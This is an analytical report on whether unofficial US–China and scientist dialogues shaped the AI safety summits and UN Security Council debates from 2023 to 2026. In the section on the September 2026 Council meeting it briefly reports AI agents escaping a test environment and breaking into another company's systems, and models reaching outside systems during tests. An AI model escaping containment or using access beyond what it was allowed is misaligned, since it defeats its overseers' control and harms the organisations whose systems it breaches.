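There is better testimony about the use of Track II dialogues in efforts to resume military talks between the United States and China. China cut off those talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council at the time. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she recalls that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how to resume the talks, including at what level and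 on which topics. American officials then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks. Nobody has given a comparable account of the Geneva talks, in which a named official who held the relevant post explains what was proposed and what happened to the idea.

### The dates

The Security Council met on 18 July 2023. The press accounts date the first Geneva meeting only to July, so it is unclear from them which meeting came first.

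Even then, it might have come too late. Diplomats need time to write and clear a speech, and the Council's president has to find outside speakers in advance. Experts who met in the first week of July could have influenced what a minister or briefer said, but a meeting on the 16th would have left very little time for that. The talks also probably weren't why the Council took up AI. Its presidency rotates alphabetically, so Britain knew well ahead that it would preside in July and could plan accordingly. The Shaikh Group may have told British officials about its plans weeks earlier, but it had no results to give them then.

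If the first Geneva meeting came after 18 July, its participants could have discussed what they had heard from the Council. In that case, the Council might have influenced the talks, and the talks might have influenced the summit.

The dates fit the summit better, because both Geneva meetings came before it opened on 1 November. The meetings cannot explain why Britain held the summit, since Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced it in June, but they could have affected the programme or the text. The July meeting is more likely to have done so, because it left British officials at least three months to use anything they learned. By October they had less room to change the text, although a report on what Chinese experts would accept might still have helped them in the final negotiations.

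### Who could have carried the ideas

Anthropic took part in the Geneva talks, and one of its co-founders, Jack Clark, briefed the Security Council. IET's *UN officials call for AI regulation during Security Council meeting* names him and Zeng Yi, a Chinese professor, as the experts who addressed the session. (IET mistakenly places the meeting in London instead of New York.) Anthropic's involvement in both is the closest connection between the talks and the Council, but the press accounts do not say whom it sent to Geneva or whether Clark had heard from them before he spoke.

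Zeng worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is state-backed, but so are many Chinese research institutions. He also co-directed a China–UK centre on AI ethics, so British diplomats could easily have found him without the Shaikh Group's help.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere attended both the Geneva talks and the Bletchley summit, but this is weak evidence that the talks influenced the summit. The summit was about the most advanced AI systems, so its hosts would have wanted the leading developers there anyway. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and it is not publicly known whether anyone from the Geneva talks had briefed him. Tsinghua was also meeting Brookings in a separate dialogue during these years, so if a Tsinghua expert's idea did reach officials, it may not have come from Geneva.

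Britain is the most plausible link between the Geneva talks and the official forums. British officials reportedly knew about the talks in advance. The transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* shows the United Kingdom presiding over the Security Council, and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, led the session. Britain also hosted the summit and chose its guests. British officials could therefore have put an idea from Geneva into a minister's speech in July and then into the summit programme without first persuading another government. But the accounts do not mention anyone telling them after the talks what the participants had discussed.

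Those officials also had a more direct way to learn what the companies thought. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes how Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak at Downing Street to discuss AI in May 2023, about two months before the first Geneva meeting. If a company's proposal was raised at the summit, its chief executive could have delivered it in person rather than through the Geneva talks.

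Britain could have learned more about the Chinese side from the talks. Sunak's government faced criticism for inviting China to the summit, and it might have been reassured to hear that Tsinghua's experts were willing to discuss AI safety with American companies. This is perhaps the most plausible way the talks could have mattered, but it is a guess. Even access, the lowest of the four degrees of influence, is likely but unconfirmed, because no named witness or public document shows that an official heard a particular proposal from Geneva.

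### The objection to company-led diplomacy

Companies have a financial interest in the rules they will have to follow. In July 2023, the month of the first Geneva meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic also made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. A company benefits from standards that it already meets or that cost its competitors more. If it develops proposals in private with foreign experts, outsiders cannot tell which ones would make AI safer and which would mainly help the company. Smaller developers and civil society groups also have no chance to object while the proposals remain private.

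The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to use developers' expertise in talks with China "while being aware of companies' own interests". It recommends including developers because they know their own products better than anyone else does. Under this advice, the government runs the talks and can allow for the companies' bias. The press accounts of the Geneva talks do not mention any officials present who could have done this.

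The companies also had no way to check whether China would comply with any agreement. They cannot inspect a Chinese data centre, and a Tsinghua professor cannot make promises for ByteDance or Baidu. Governments have struggled with the same problem. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes how an earlier US-China pledge against hacking for commercial advantage failed. The pledge depended on a government's "intent", and neither country trusted the other to judge that.

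This is a strong objection to companies negotiating an agreement, but a weaker one to companies exploring ideas. The American scientists at Pugwash could not verify Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty either. The two governments verified compliance themselves, largely with satellites. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the companies in Geneva promised anything on behalf of the United States.

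IAPS raises the risk that Track II talks in general could leak technical knowledge. That risk is greater with company staff, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic know more about building powerful systems than most academics do. The same knowledge makes them more useful in a safety discussion.

One participant defended the talks, telling the Financial Times that there was "no way for us to set international standards" on AI safety without agreement among these actors. If they did agree, it would be "much easier to bring the others along." The argument is strong for the American side, because a safety standard is not much use if the companies building the most advanced systems cannot or will not apply it. Xu and Sun, the latter a fellow at Tsinghua, also wanted companies and scientists to take part in US–China exchanges (*More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, 2024).

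This argument is less convincing for the Chinese side, since the companies that would have to apply a standard in China were not there. The participants might answer that persuading the state matters more in China. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a system in which generative AI products go through a security review and government registration. Companies had registered at least 117 products by March 2024. Academics can also reach the people who write the rules. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, led a group that drafted its own version of a national AI law, and officials from the foreign ministry and the internet regulator attended a meeting to discuss it. A well-connected professor might therefore do more to establish a Chinese standard than an engineer at Tencent, but without the participants' names, it is impossible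 to say whether anyone in Geneva had such connections.

### After the October meeting

One negotiator told the Financial Times that the participants planned to meet again to work on scientific and technical proposals for making AI systems follow the laws and values of each society. The press accounts give no date or place for that meeting and mention no joint statement from the first two rounds. DailyAI concludes that "we ultimately know little of the outcome".

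The lack of a text may have been deliberate. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who took part in several Track II discussions on AI in 2026, told KPBS that people speak more candidly when they do not need to reach a public consensus.

The talks were unusual in having so many people from AI companies. Most participants in the dialogues Concordia AI studied were foreign policy and military experts. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, and only two were mainly about the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. ChinaTalk later cited a Concordia AI count of 12 dialogues, so the format became more common.

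Firstpost and Asia Business Daily mention the Geneva talks alongside a written statement by Chinese and Western scientists that called for tighter controls on advanced AI. The statement came from a separate dialogue, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which also met in October 2023.

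## The scientists' meeting at Ditchley Park and the UK AI Safety Summit

Nineteen people signed a statement after meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. They published it on 31 October, the day before the UK opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The statement's influence is much easier to test than that of the Geneva company talks, because anyone can compare what the signatories asked for with what the governments agreed.

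### What the scientists asked for

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, organised the event with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell heads, and the Ditchley Foundation. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023), one purpose was to "inform intergovernmental processes".

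Nobody signed as a serving government official, but Sana Khareghani had once headed the UK government's Office for AI. At least one participant therefore had former colleagues in the government hosting the summit.

The full statement appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories warned that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity within decades and called for an international process to coordinate how governments deal with advanced AI.

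Several requests would give governments more information about what companies were building. Developers would have to register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from it. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would check the security and safety of the most advanced models. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments, risk management plans and predictions of how their systems would behave.

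The scientists also wanted governments to define red lines. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross these lines. The scientists did not propose where to draw the lines.

These requests depend on each other. A government cannot have every copy of a system shut down unless it knows who has the copies, which it would learn from registration. Regulators also cannot judge a developer's safety case without risk assessments and audits. A summit that accepted only the easier requests would therefore lose much of the benefit of the whole plan.

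The scientists wanted a global network of institutions for AI safety research and governance. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

By 31 October it was too late for a public statement to change much at the summit. The participants could have briefed officials privately after the meeting, but neither FAR AI nor the Center for Human-Compatible AI describes any such briefing. (Fynn Heide, who signed the statement and was its press contact, also co-wrote the advice to organisers that Guest and colleagues published the same day.)

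### How Britain made the agenda

The British government had chosen the summit's subject well before the scientists met. In a press release that Bletchley Park (2023) carried on 24 August, it promised talks on international action to guarantee safety "at the frontier of AI technology". On 4 September the UK government published five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and of the need for action
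- a "forward process" for international collaboration on safety
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, including how to evaluate models
- a showcase of the good that safe AI could do

Two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, then began formal discussions with other countries and some AI companies. The government said it had based the objectives on an initial round of consultation. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had met a group of civil society organisations the week before.

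Most of the public consultation came afterwards. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarises it, covering 24 events held with partners such as the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Participants broadly accepted the focus on frontier AI but also raised deepfakes, bias and job losses. Since the objectives were already public, these events could more easily influence what delegates said about the subject than change the subject.

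The government also published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October and a guide to safety practices for developers on 27 October. Seven leading companies published their own safety policies on the same day as the guide. Delegates therefore already had a lot of material to read when the Ditchley statement came out.

Clifford attributed the short guest list to the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 representatives attended. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 companies and industry bodies on the official list, half of them American.

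### The Declaration and China's signature

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Diplomats must have negotiated most of it beforehand, but the summit papers do not include earlier drafts or show who proposed which phrase.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the final text and shows the compromise they reached. The governments would collaborate "as appropriate" and might classify risks according to "national circumstances". They also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. A government could sign this without changing any of its laws. Compulsory registration would have required many of them to pass new laws, which is probably enough to explain why it is missing.

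China's signature attracted the most attention. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who led its delegation, spoke at the opening session, and a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post described China's participation as a first for Western efforts to manage AI safely. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation wanted developing countries to have more say in governing AI. The Declaration includes promises to help developing countries build their AI capacity, which Brazil, India, Kenya and other signatories also had reason to want.

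The Ditchley meeting might have made it easier for China to sign. Senior scientists from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had just agreed with Western colleagues that advanced AI might escape human control. A Chinese official who wanted to sign could have cited them as evidence that the concern was not just Western. But no British or Chinese official describes this happening in the published accounts of the summit, and Britain had already invited China.

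China's involvement also had limits. On 2 November a smaller group agreed that governments should help test new models before release. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed this commitment. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but none of these four. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post noted that the Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to one meeting on safety and security risks.

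### The statement beside the summit's texts

The Declaration contains what the governments agreed. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also covers ideas that participants raised but did not agree on, so a request that appears only there has made less progress than one in the Declaration.

| The scientists' request | Bletchley Declaration | Chair's summary | Result |
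|---|---|---|---|
| An international coordination process | More cooperation through existing forums and future summits | Next summits in South Korea and France | Matched |
| Compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold | Nothing | Nothing | Absent |
| Monitoring of large data centres and tracking of incidents | Nothing | Nothing | Absent |
| Compulsory independent audits | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Companies agree to support independent testing of their next models | Weakened |
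| Compulsory sharing of risk assessments with the authorities | Governments "encourage" transparency about plans to manage harmful capabilities | Participants press developers to publish safety policies | Weakened |
| Red lines, with shutdown of every copy | Nothing | A suggestion of off-switches for AI in critical infrastructure | Weakened |
| Proof of safety during training and before deployment | Nothing | A suggestion of proof before deployment in some cases, and of government testing during training | Weakened |
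| A global network of safety research and governance institutions | Support for an international research network | The UK's new AI Safety Institute will work with those of other countries | Matched |
| A third of AI research spending on safety | Nothing | Nothing | Absent |

Two of the scientists' nine requests match the Declaration, four appear in it in a weaker form, and three are missing. Counting the two as matches is generous, because they are the vaguest requests. Almost any promise to keep meeting would count as a coordination process. The Declaration's network is for research, whereas the scientists also wanted institutions to work on governance. The missing requests would have created new legal duties or cost companies a lot of money.

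The governments also described the danger more cautiously. They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not call AI an existential risk. At the summit's session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk but that they could not rule one out from future systems, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summaries of the first day's roundtables.

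### Older sources for the same ideas

The two matches are poor evidence of Ditchley's influence because the British government had the ideas first. Its second objective, published in September, was a process for international collaboration, and its fourth was joint research. The scientists might have persuaded officials to prefer a "network", but the word is too common to be evidence of that. The government could even have influenced the scientists' wording, since they wrote about "frontier AI" two months after it had announced a summit on AI's "frontier".

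Other outsiders also claimed some of the credit. Cuéllar said that Carnegie staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes, arguing for an international panel of experts and for testing models before release, and advising on how an AI institute might succeed. He had access, since he chaired one of the roundtables and attended the closed final session with Sunak. But he was promoting his own institution and was wrong about who signed the testing commitment, so the rest of his account may be unreliable too. If he is right, officials were hearing similar proposals from several groups, and the Ditchley meeting was at most one source of them.

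The scientists have a stronger claim to influencing ideas that governments discussed but did not adopt. The September objectives do not mention making developers prove that their models are safe. When the Ditchley statement came out, Bengio called on developers to prove this before training and deploying their systems, and Russell said that those who could not should not be allowed to build them. Then, at Bletchley, participants in the roundtable on the role of scientists wanted the burden of proof to stay with AI vendors and called for "non-removable off switches".

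That is close to the Ditchley position, and some of the same people may have been present. The summaries do not attribute remarks to speakers, so they do not show whether any of them raised it. Even if Russell did, he probably did not need a dialogue to think of it, because he and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another signatory, had published research on off-switches several years earlier. The meeting may have gained the idea Chinese supporters, which would be useful at an international summit, but the summaries do not mention that.

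Participants agreed to return to these more ambitious ideas at the next two summits. If the Ditchley group proposed them, it influenced the agenda of those summits but not what the governments agreed at this one.

### Bengio's report and the people who attended

At the summit, the governments backed a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain's technology department commissioned Bengio to chair the group that would write it. At a roundtable on the second day, participants said that countries should nominate members of an advisory panel, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The report, now called the International AI Safety Report, came out in an interim edition in May 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025, each shortly before the next summit.

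Yoshua Bengio's appointment is the clearest personal link between Ditchley and an official process. He helped convene the unofficial dialogue and within weeks was chosen to lead an official report, a role that FAR AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists in his biography. But British officials had good reasons to choose him anyway, since he was one of the most famous AI researchers in the world and already sat on a UN scientific advisory body. Ditchley could be credited with the appointment only if an official said that the meeting had affected the choice, perhaps by showing that Bengio could work with Chinese scientists.

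The scientists had not requested the report either. The UK government says participants in its own consultation had called for a "synthesised assessment" of the evidence, and adds that Britain would be well placed to lead one. It published this on 31 October, but Sunak had already proposed such a report in a speech on 26 October. Officials may have taken the idea from the earlier consultation events, or may have highlighted a comment that supported the prime minister's plan. Bengio's brief to assess the science also gave him little room to press for registration or red lines.

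Zeng Yi, the other signatory with a documented role, chaired the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI. But he had briefed the Security Council in July, and British officials already knew him.

The other Ditchley participants' attendance is harder to establish because the official guest list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists organisations, not people. About half of the 19 signatories worked for organisations on the list, including Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Tsinghua is not on the list, although two of the four conveners worked there. Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry* quotes Yao as speaking "at the summit", but part of the quotation matches his remark in the Ditchley press release word for word. The reporter may have confused the two events, so the article is weak evidence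 that Yao attended.

Brookings and Concordia AI were also on the list. Both were involved in unofficial dialogue with China or studied it, so Ditchley was not the only possible source of ideas from such talks.

### The groups that felt shut out

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, human rights groups and academics, wrote to Sunak on 30 October to complain that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories objected that the companies building the most powerful systems were helping to write the rules, while the meeting neglected harms that people already faced, such as workers losing their jobs because of an algorithm and lenders profiling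 applicants by identity or postcode.

The government does not seem to have replied to the letter directly, but it had defended its choices in other papers. Space was limited, and it had held the 24 consultation events partly for people who could not attend. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that existing international processes and national policies were the best place to deal with other AI risks. Sunak also defended the focus on extreme dangers in his speech of 26 October. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports that he said people need not lose sleep over existential risk, but that its consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised.

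This is a reasonable defence of the narrow agenda but a weaker one of the guest list, because the organisers could still have invited a union to a summit on frontier AI. The official list includes no unions, so the complaint about workers was fair.

However, the list includes 46 academic and civil society organisations, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The AI Now Institute signed the letter and also received an invitation. On the second day, its executive director, Amba Kak, warned government leaders and company executives about the power of a handful of firms, according to the institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023). Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, had feared such voices would be excluded, but he told PoliticsHome he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of people who took part.

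The critics' concerns also appear in the Declaration, where the governments mentioned employment, privacy, bias and human rights before the dangers of frontier AI. Judging by the texts alone, the Declaration reflects the outside groups' concerns at least as well as the scientists', even though the groups published their letter only a day earlier. Most likely, neither document affected the Declaration much and governments already cared about these subjects.

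### From Seoul to Geneva

The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The day before it opened, 25 AI scientists published a paper in *Science* with policy recommendations for world leaders. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reports their complaint that governments had done too little since Bletchley. The scientists again published too late to change much in the official text.

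Two results from Seoul resemble the Ditchley requests. Several governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in an international network. Sixteen companies also promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

The second commitment is the closest that the early summits came to red lines, but it was voluntary and let companies choose their own thresholds. The roundtable that Donelan chaired at Bletchley is also a more obvious source for it than Ditchley. The roundtable covered companies' plans for scaling up AI responsibly, and its agenda included risk thresholds and advance commitments to safety measures.

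France held the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Its agenda was now much broader than safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. An unofficial group that wanted limits on the most powerful systems therefore had a less receptive host and more topics to compete with. The Ditchley scientists continued their own series of meetings, with one in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

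India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made development its main theme. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, prepared for it on a much larger scale than the Ditchley group had for Bletchley. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) describes 22 events that ORF held between August 2025 and January 2026, in cities including Cairo, Johannesburg, Geneva and Abu Dhabi. It says the conclusions would inform the summit's discussions and contribute to the leaders' declaration.

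They wrote this before the summit, so it is a prediction, not evidence that the declaration adopted any of the proposals. Some of the proposals would be easy to look for in the final text. The Cairo meeting proposed a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund, and participants in Johannesburg wanted an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. If the leaders had adopted one of these by name, ORF could reasonably claim to have influenced the wording. Most of its recommendations are much less distinctive. Training workers and including poorer countries were already among India's official themes for the summit, so mentioning them in the declaration would be weak evidence of ORF's influence.

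ORF was also close to its own government. India's foreign ministry was a partner in two of the events, and Indian diplomatic missions were partners in those in Geneva and Paris. These ties gave the participants excellent access but make it harder to tell whose ideas they were discussing. For example, ORF recommended stronger protection for countries' control of their own data, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for respect for data sovereignty when he opened the leaders' session on 19 February. Modi may have taken the idea from ORF, or ORF may have been repeating government policy.

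At the same session Switzerland announced that it would host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). The Swiss hope to make the city a permanent centre for international talks on AI. Britain published its objectives for the Bletchley summit about two months beforehand. If Switzerland follows a similar timetable, unofficial groups will need to reach its officials well before it publishes its own objectives to have much chance of influencing the agenda.

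## The UN Security Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. Scientists or company executives spoke at all four, but none ended with an agreed text. The Council has a new president every month and no permanent place on its agenda for AI, whereas a government that hosts an AI summit works on the final text for months, and outsiders know whom to approach.

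### How an outsider gets in

Individual governments decide when the Council discusses AI. Members receive no regular report on new technology, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that tracks the Council's work. The subject comes up when a Council president picks it for a "signature event" or when members arrange an informal discussion. For a signature event, the president also writes a concept note with questions for the delegates and invites the briefers.

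An outsider with a proposal therefore needs a government that will soon preside over the Council. The presidency rotates alphabetically, so the next holders are easy to predict. Britain, South Korea and France convened three of the four meetings and also hosted the first three AI summits. They had staff working on AI and policies to promote, and anyone who knew the summit team in London, Seoul or Paris could probably reach the Council too.

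A briefer can speak on the record for a few minutes, but only a Council member can put a resolution to a vote. The alternative is a presidential statement, which the president issues on the Council's behalf. It is weaker than a resolution but in one respect harder to get, because it requires consensus. Any of the fifteen members can block it, whereas only the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

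Members can also invite outsiders to an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that does not count as a Council meeting. Nearly two-thirds of the 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025 took this form, according to Security Council Report. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI and disinformation in December 2023. Greece held another on trustworthy AI in April 2025, with France, South Korea and several countries outside the Council. These meetings cannot decide anything, but they let diplomats question technical experts about an unfamiliar subject. They may also help a government prepare a bigger event, since South Korea and France each held a formal meeting on AI within a year and a half of the April 2025 meeting.

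### The first two meetings

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting of 18 July 2023, which the Geneva company talks had supposedly fed into. He said that governments "urgently need to shape the global governance of transformative technologies", according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said AI should not become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. China was worried about the technology getting out of control, while the United States was worried about how governments, presumably including China's, would use it.

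António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one possible model. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments could not leave AI to companies, and that regulation would have to start with the ability to test what a system can do. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted the UN to play the central role in a global framework. Brazil accepted that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but did not want governments to treat the whole subject as a security problem.

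The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. Guterres repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and urged members to lead by example in preventing a destabilising militarisation of AI, according to Global Issues' *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024). The outside briefers were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. (The list of speakers in Digital Watch Observatory's *9821st meeting* includes a Jacob T. Schwartz, who "did not speak". New York University named LeCun's professorship after him.)

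According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, most members who spoke at these early meetings agreed on the urgent need for rules grounded in international law but disagreed about the conditions. Continuing the work was also difficult because a Council president serves for only one month and depends on later presidents to take it up. Blinken left office a month after the second meeting, which his government had convened, and the new administration did not share his interest in international rules.

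### South Korea's open debate

South Korea made AI its only signature event for September 2025, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate. It ran from 24 to 26 September, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea already had a position to advance. It and the Netherlands had drafted a General Assembly resolution on military uses of AI, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024.

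In its concept note, South Korea asked how governments could use AI for peace, which risks from its misuse were most immediate, and what the Council could do about them with its existing tools, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Security Council Report's *Overview* (2025) says that South Korea at first expected one briefer from industry and one from academia. Both of those who spoke were professors: Yejin Choi of Stanford and, by video, Yoshua Bengio, who also runs LawZero, an AI safety non-profit.

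Countries outside the Council can speak in an open debate, so this one put many more ideas on the record. Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the secretary-general on how AI affects international security. Somalia wanted members to monitor new threats from AI and invest in early warning. Singapore suggested that the Council could coordinate the response to conflicts that AI had made worse.

Morocco made the most specific proposal when it suggested a measure like Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004. That resolution obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A version for AI would cover dangerous AI capabilities in the same way. This suits the Council better than most proposals because the Council can bind every UN member and did so with Resolution 1540.

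Russia questioned whether such a broad theme fell within the Council's mandate. China called for ethical norms and accountability, and wanted to prioritise the risk that terrorists and criminals would misuse AI. The United States also had reservations because it opposed centralised international control of AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* likewise describes members as split between central governance and national frameworks.

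Britain did not offer much of a plan either. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, recalled that Britain had been the first to bring AI to the Council and warned that superintelligence was on the horizon (Lammy, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). According to the United Nations' summary, *10005th Meeting (PM)*, he said the one way forward was "resilience".

### Four briefers on 23 September 2026

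France convened the next meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during tests.

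ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) named the four briefers the day before. Three were chief executives.

| Briefer | Spoke as | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; common standards for testing models; better evaluation and verification; international reporting of serious safety incidents |
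| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | International cooperation, with accountable governments shaping the most important decisions |
| Clément Delangue | Head of Hugging Face | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; open-source models as a check on concentrated power |
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | Licences for the most advanced systems |

Amodei made the most detailed requests. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he wanted "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology, and common global tests for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he also asked for verification and incident reporting.

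The ban on biological weapons is a sensible place to start because almost every government has already promised, in the Biological Weapons Convention, not to make them. A new agreement would add little unless it also specified what governments must require of AI developers. Those requirements would include the common tests, and countries would start to disagree over them. Clark had made a similar case for testing in 2023, so this was the second time Anthropic had put the idea to the Council.

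Altman was much less specific. He said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions and that competing countries had come together before over a powerful new technology, but diplomats could not draft a text from either point.

Delangue wanted more openness and warned against "fear-based narratives". He said that the biggest risk was the gap in power between those who have advanced AI and those who do not. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This complicates the case for common safety standards, since rules that stop attackers from using a model may also stop defenders.

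Bengio said that the companies sitting beside him admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions. According to Stanciuc, Bengio also rejected their argument that competition left them no choice about how fast to go: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as needed to make each release safe, but that the risks were bigger than any one company.

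The United States rejected the larger ideas. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the Council and similar bodies should be used for sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but the press reports do not mention a specific Chinese proposal.

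France wanted an international framework. Ed Miliband, now Britain's foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain has strong views on AI and is a permanent member of the Council, yet it planned to pursue those views in another forum. The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

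### On whose behalf they spoke

The four meetings show that outsiders can address the Council, but not that Track II dialogues can feed into it. A briefer may speak for a company, for an official body or only for themselves. A dialogue feeds into a meeting only if a briefer presents something its participants worked out together, and none of the published accounts describes this happening.

Zeng later signed the Ditchley statement, but he briefed the Council three months before the scientists met, so he cannot have been reporting their conclusions. Clark's company took part in the Geneva talks, but he spoke as one of its founders. When Bengio spoke in 2025, he had been helping to run the scientists' dialogues for two years, and they may well have influenced what he said, but he appeared as a professor and the head of LawZero.

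In 2026 he was a kind of official, because he co-chaired the scientific panel that the General Assembly had created. But he was probably giving his own opinion when he called for licences. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the accounts of the meeting do not suggest that they had endorsed the call. He had also been saying since 2023 that developers should prove their systems safe before deploying them, and a licence is one way to make them do it.

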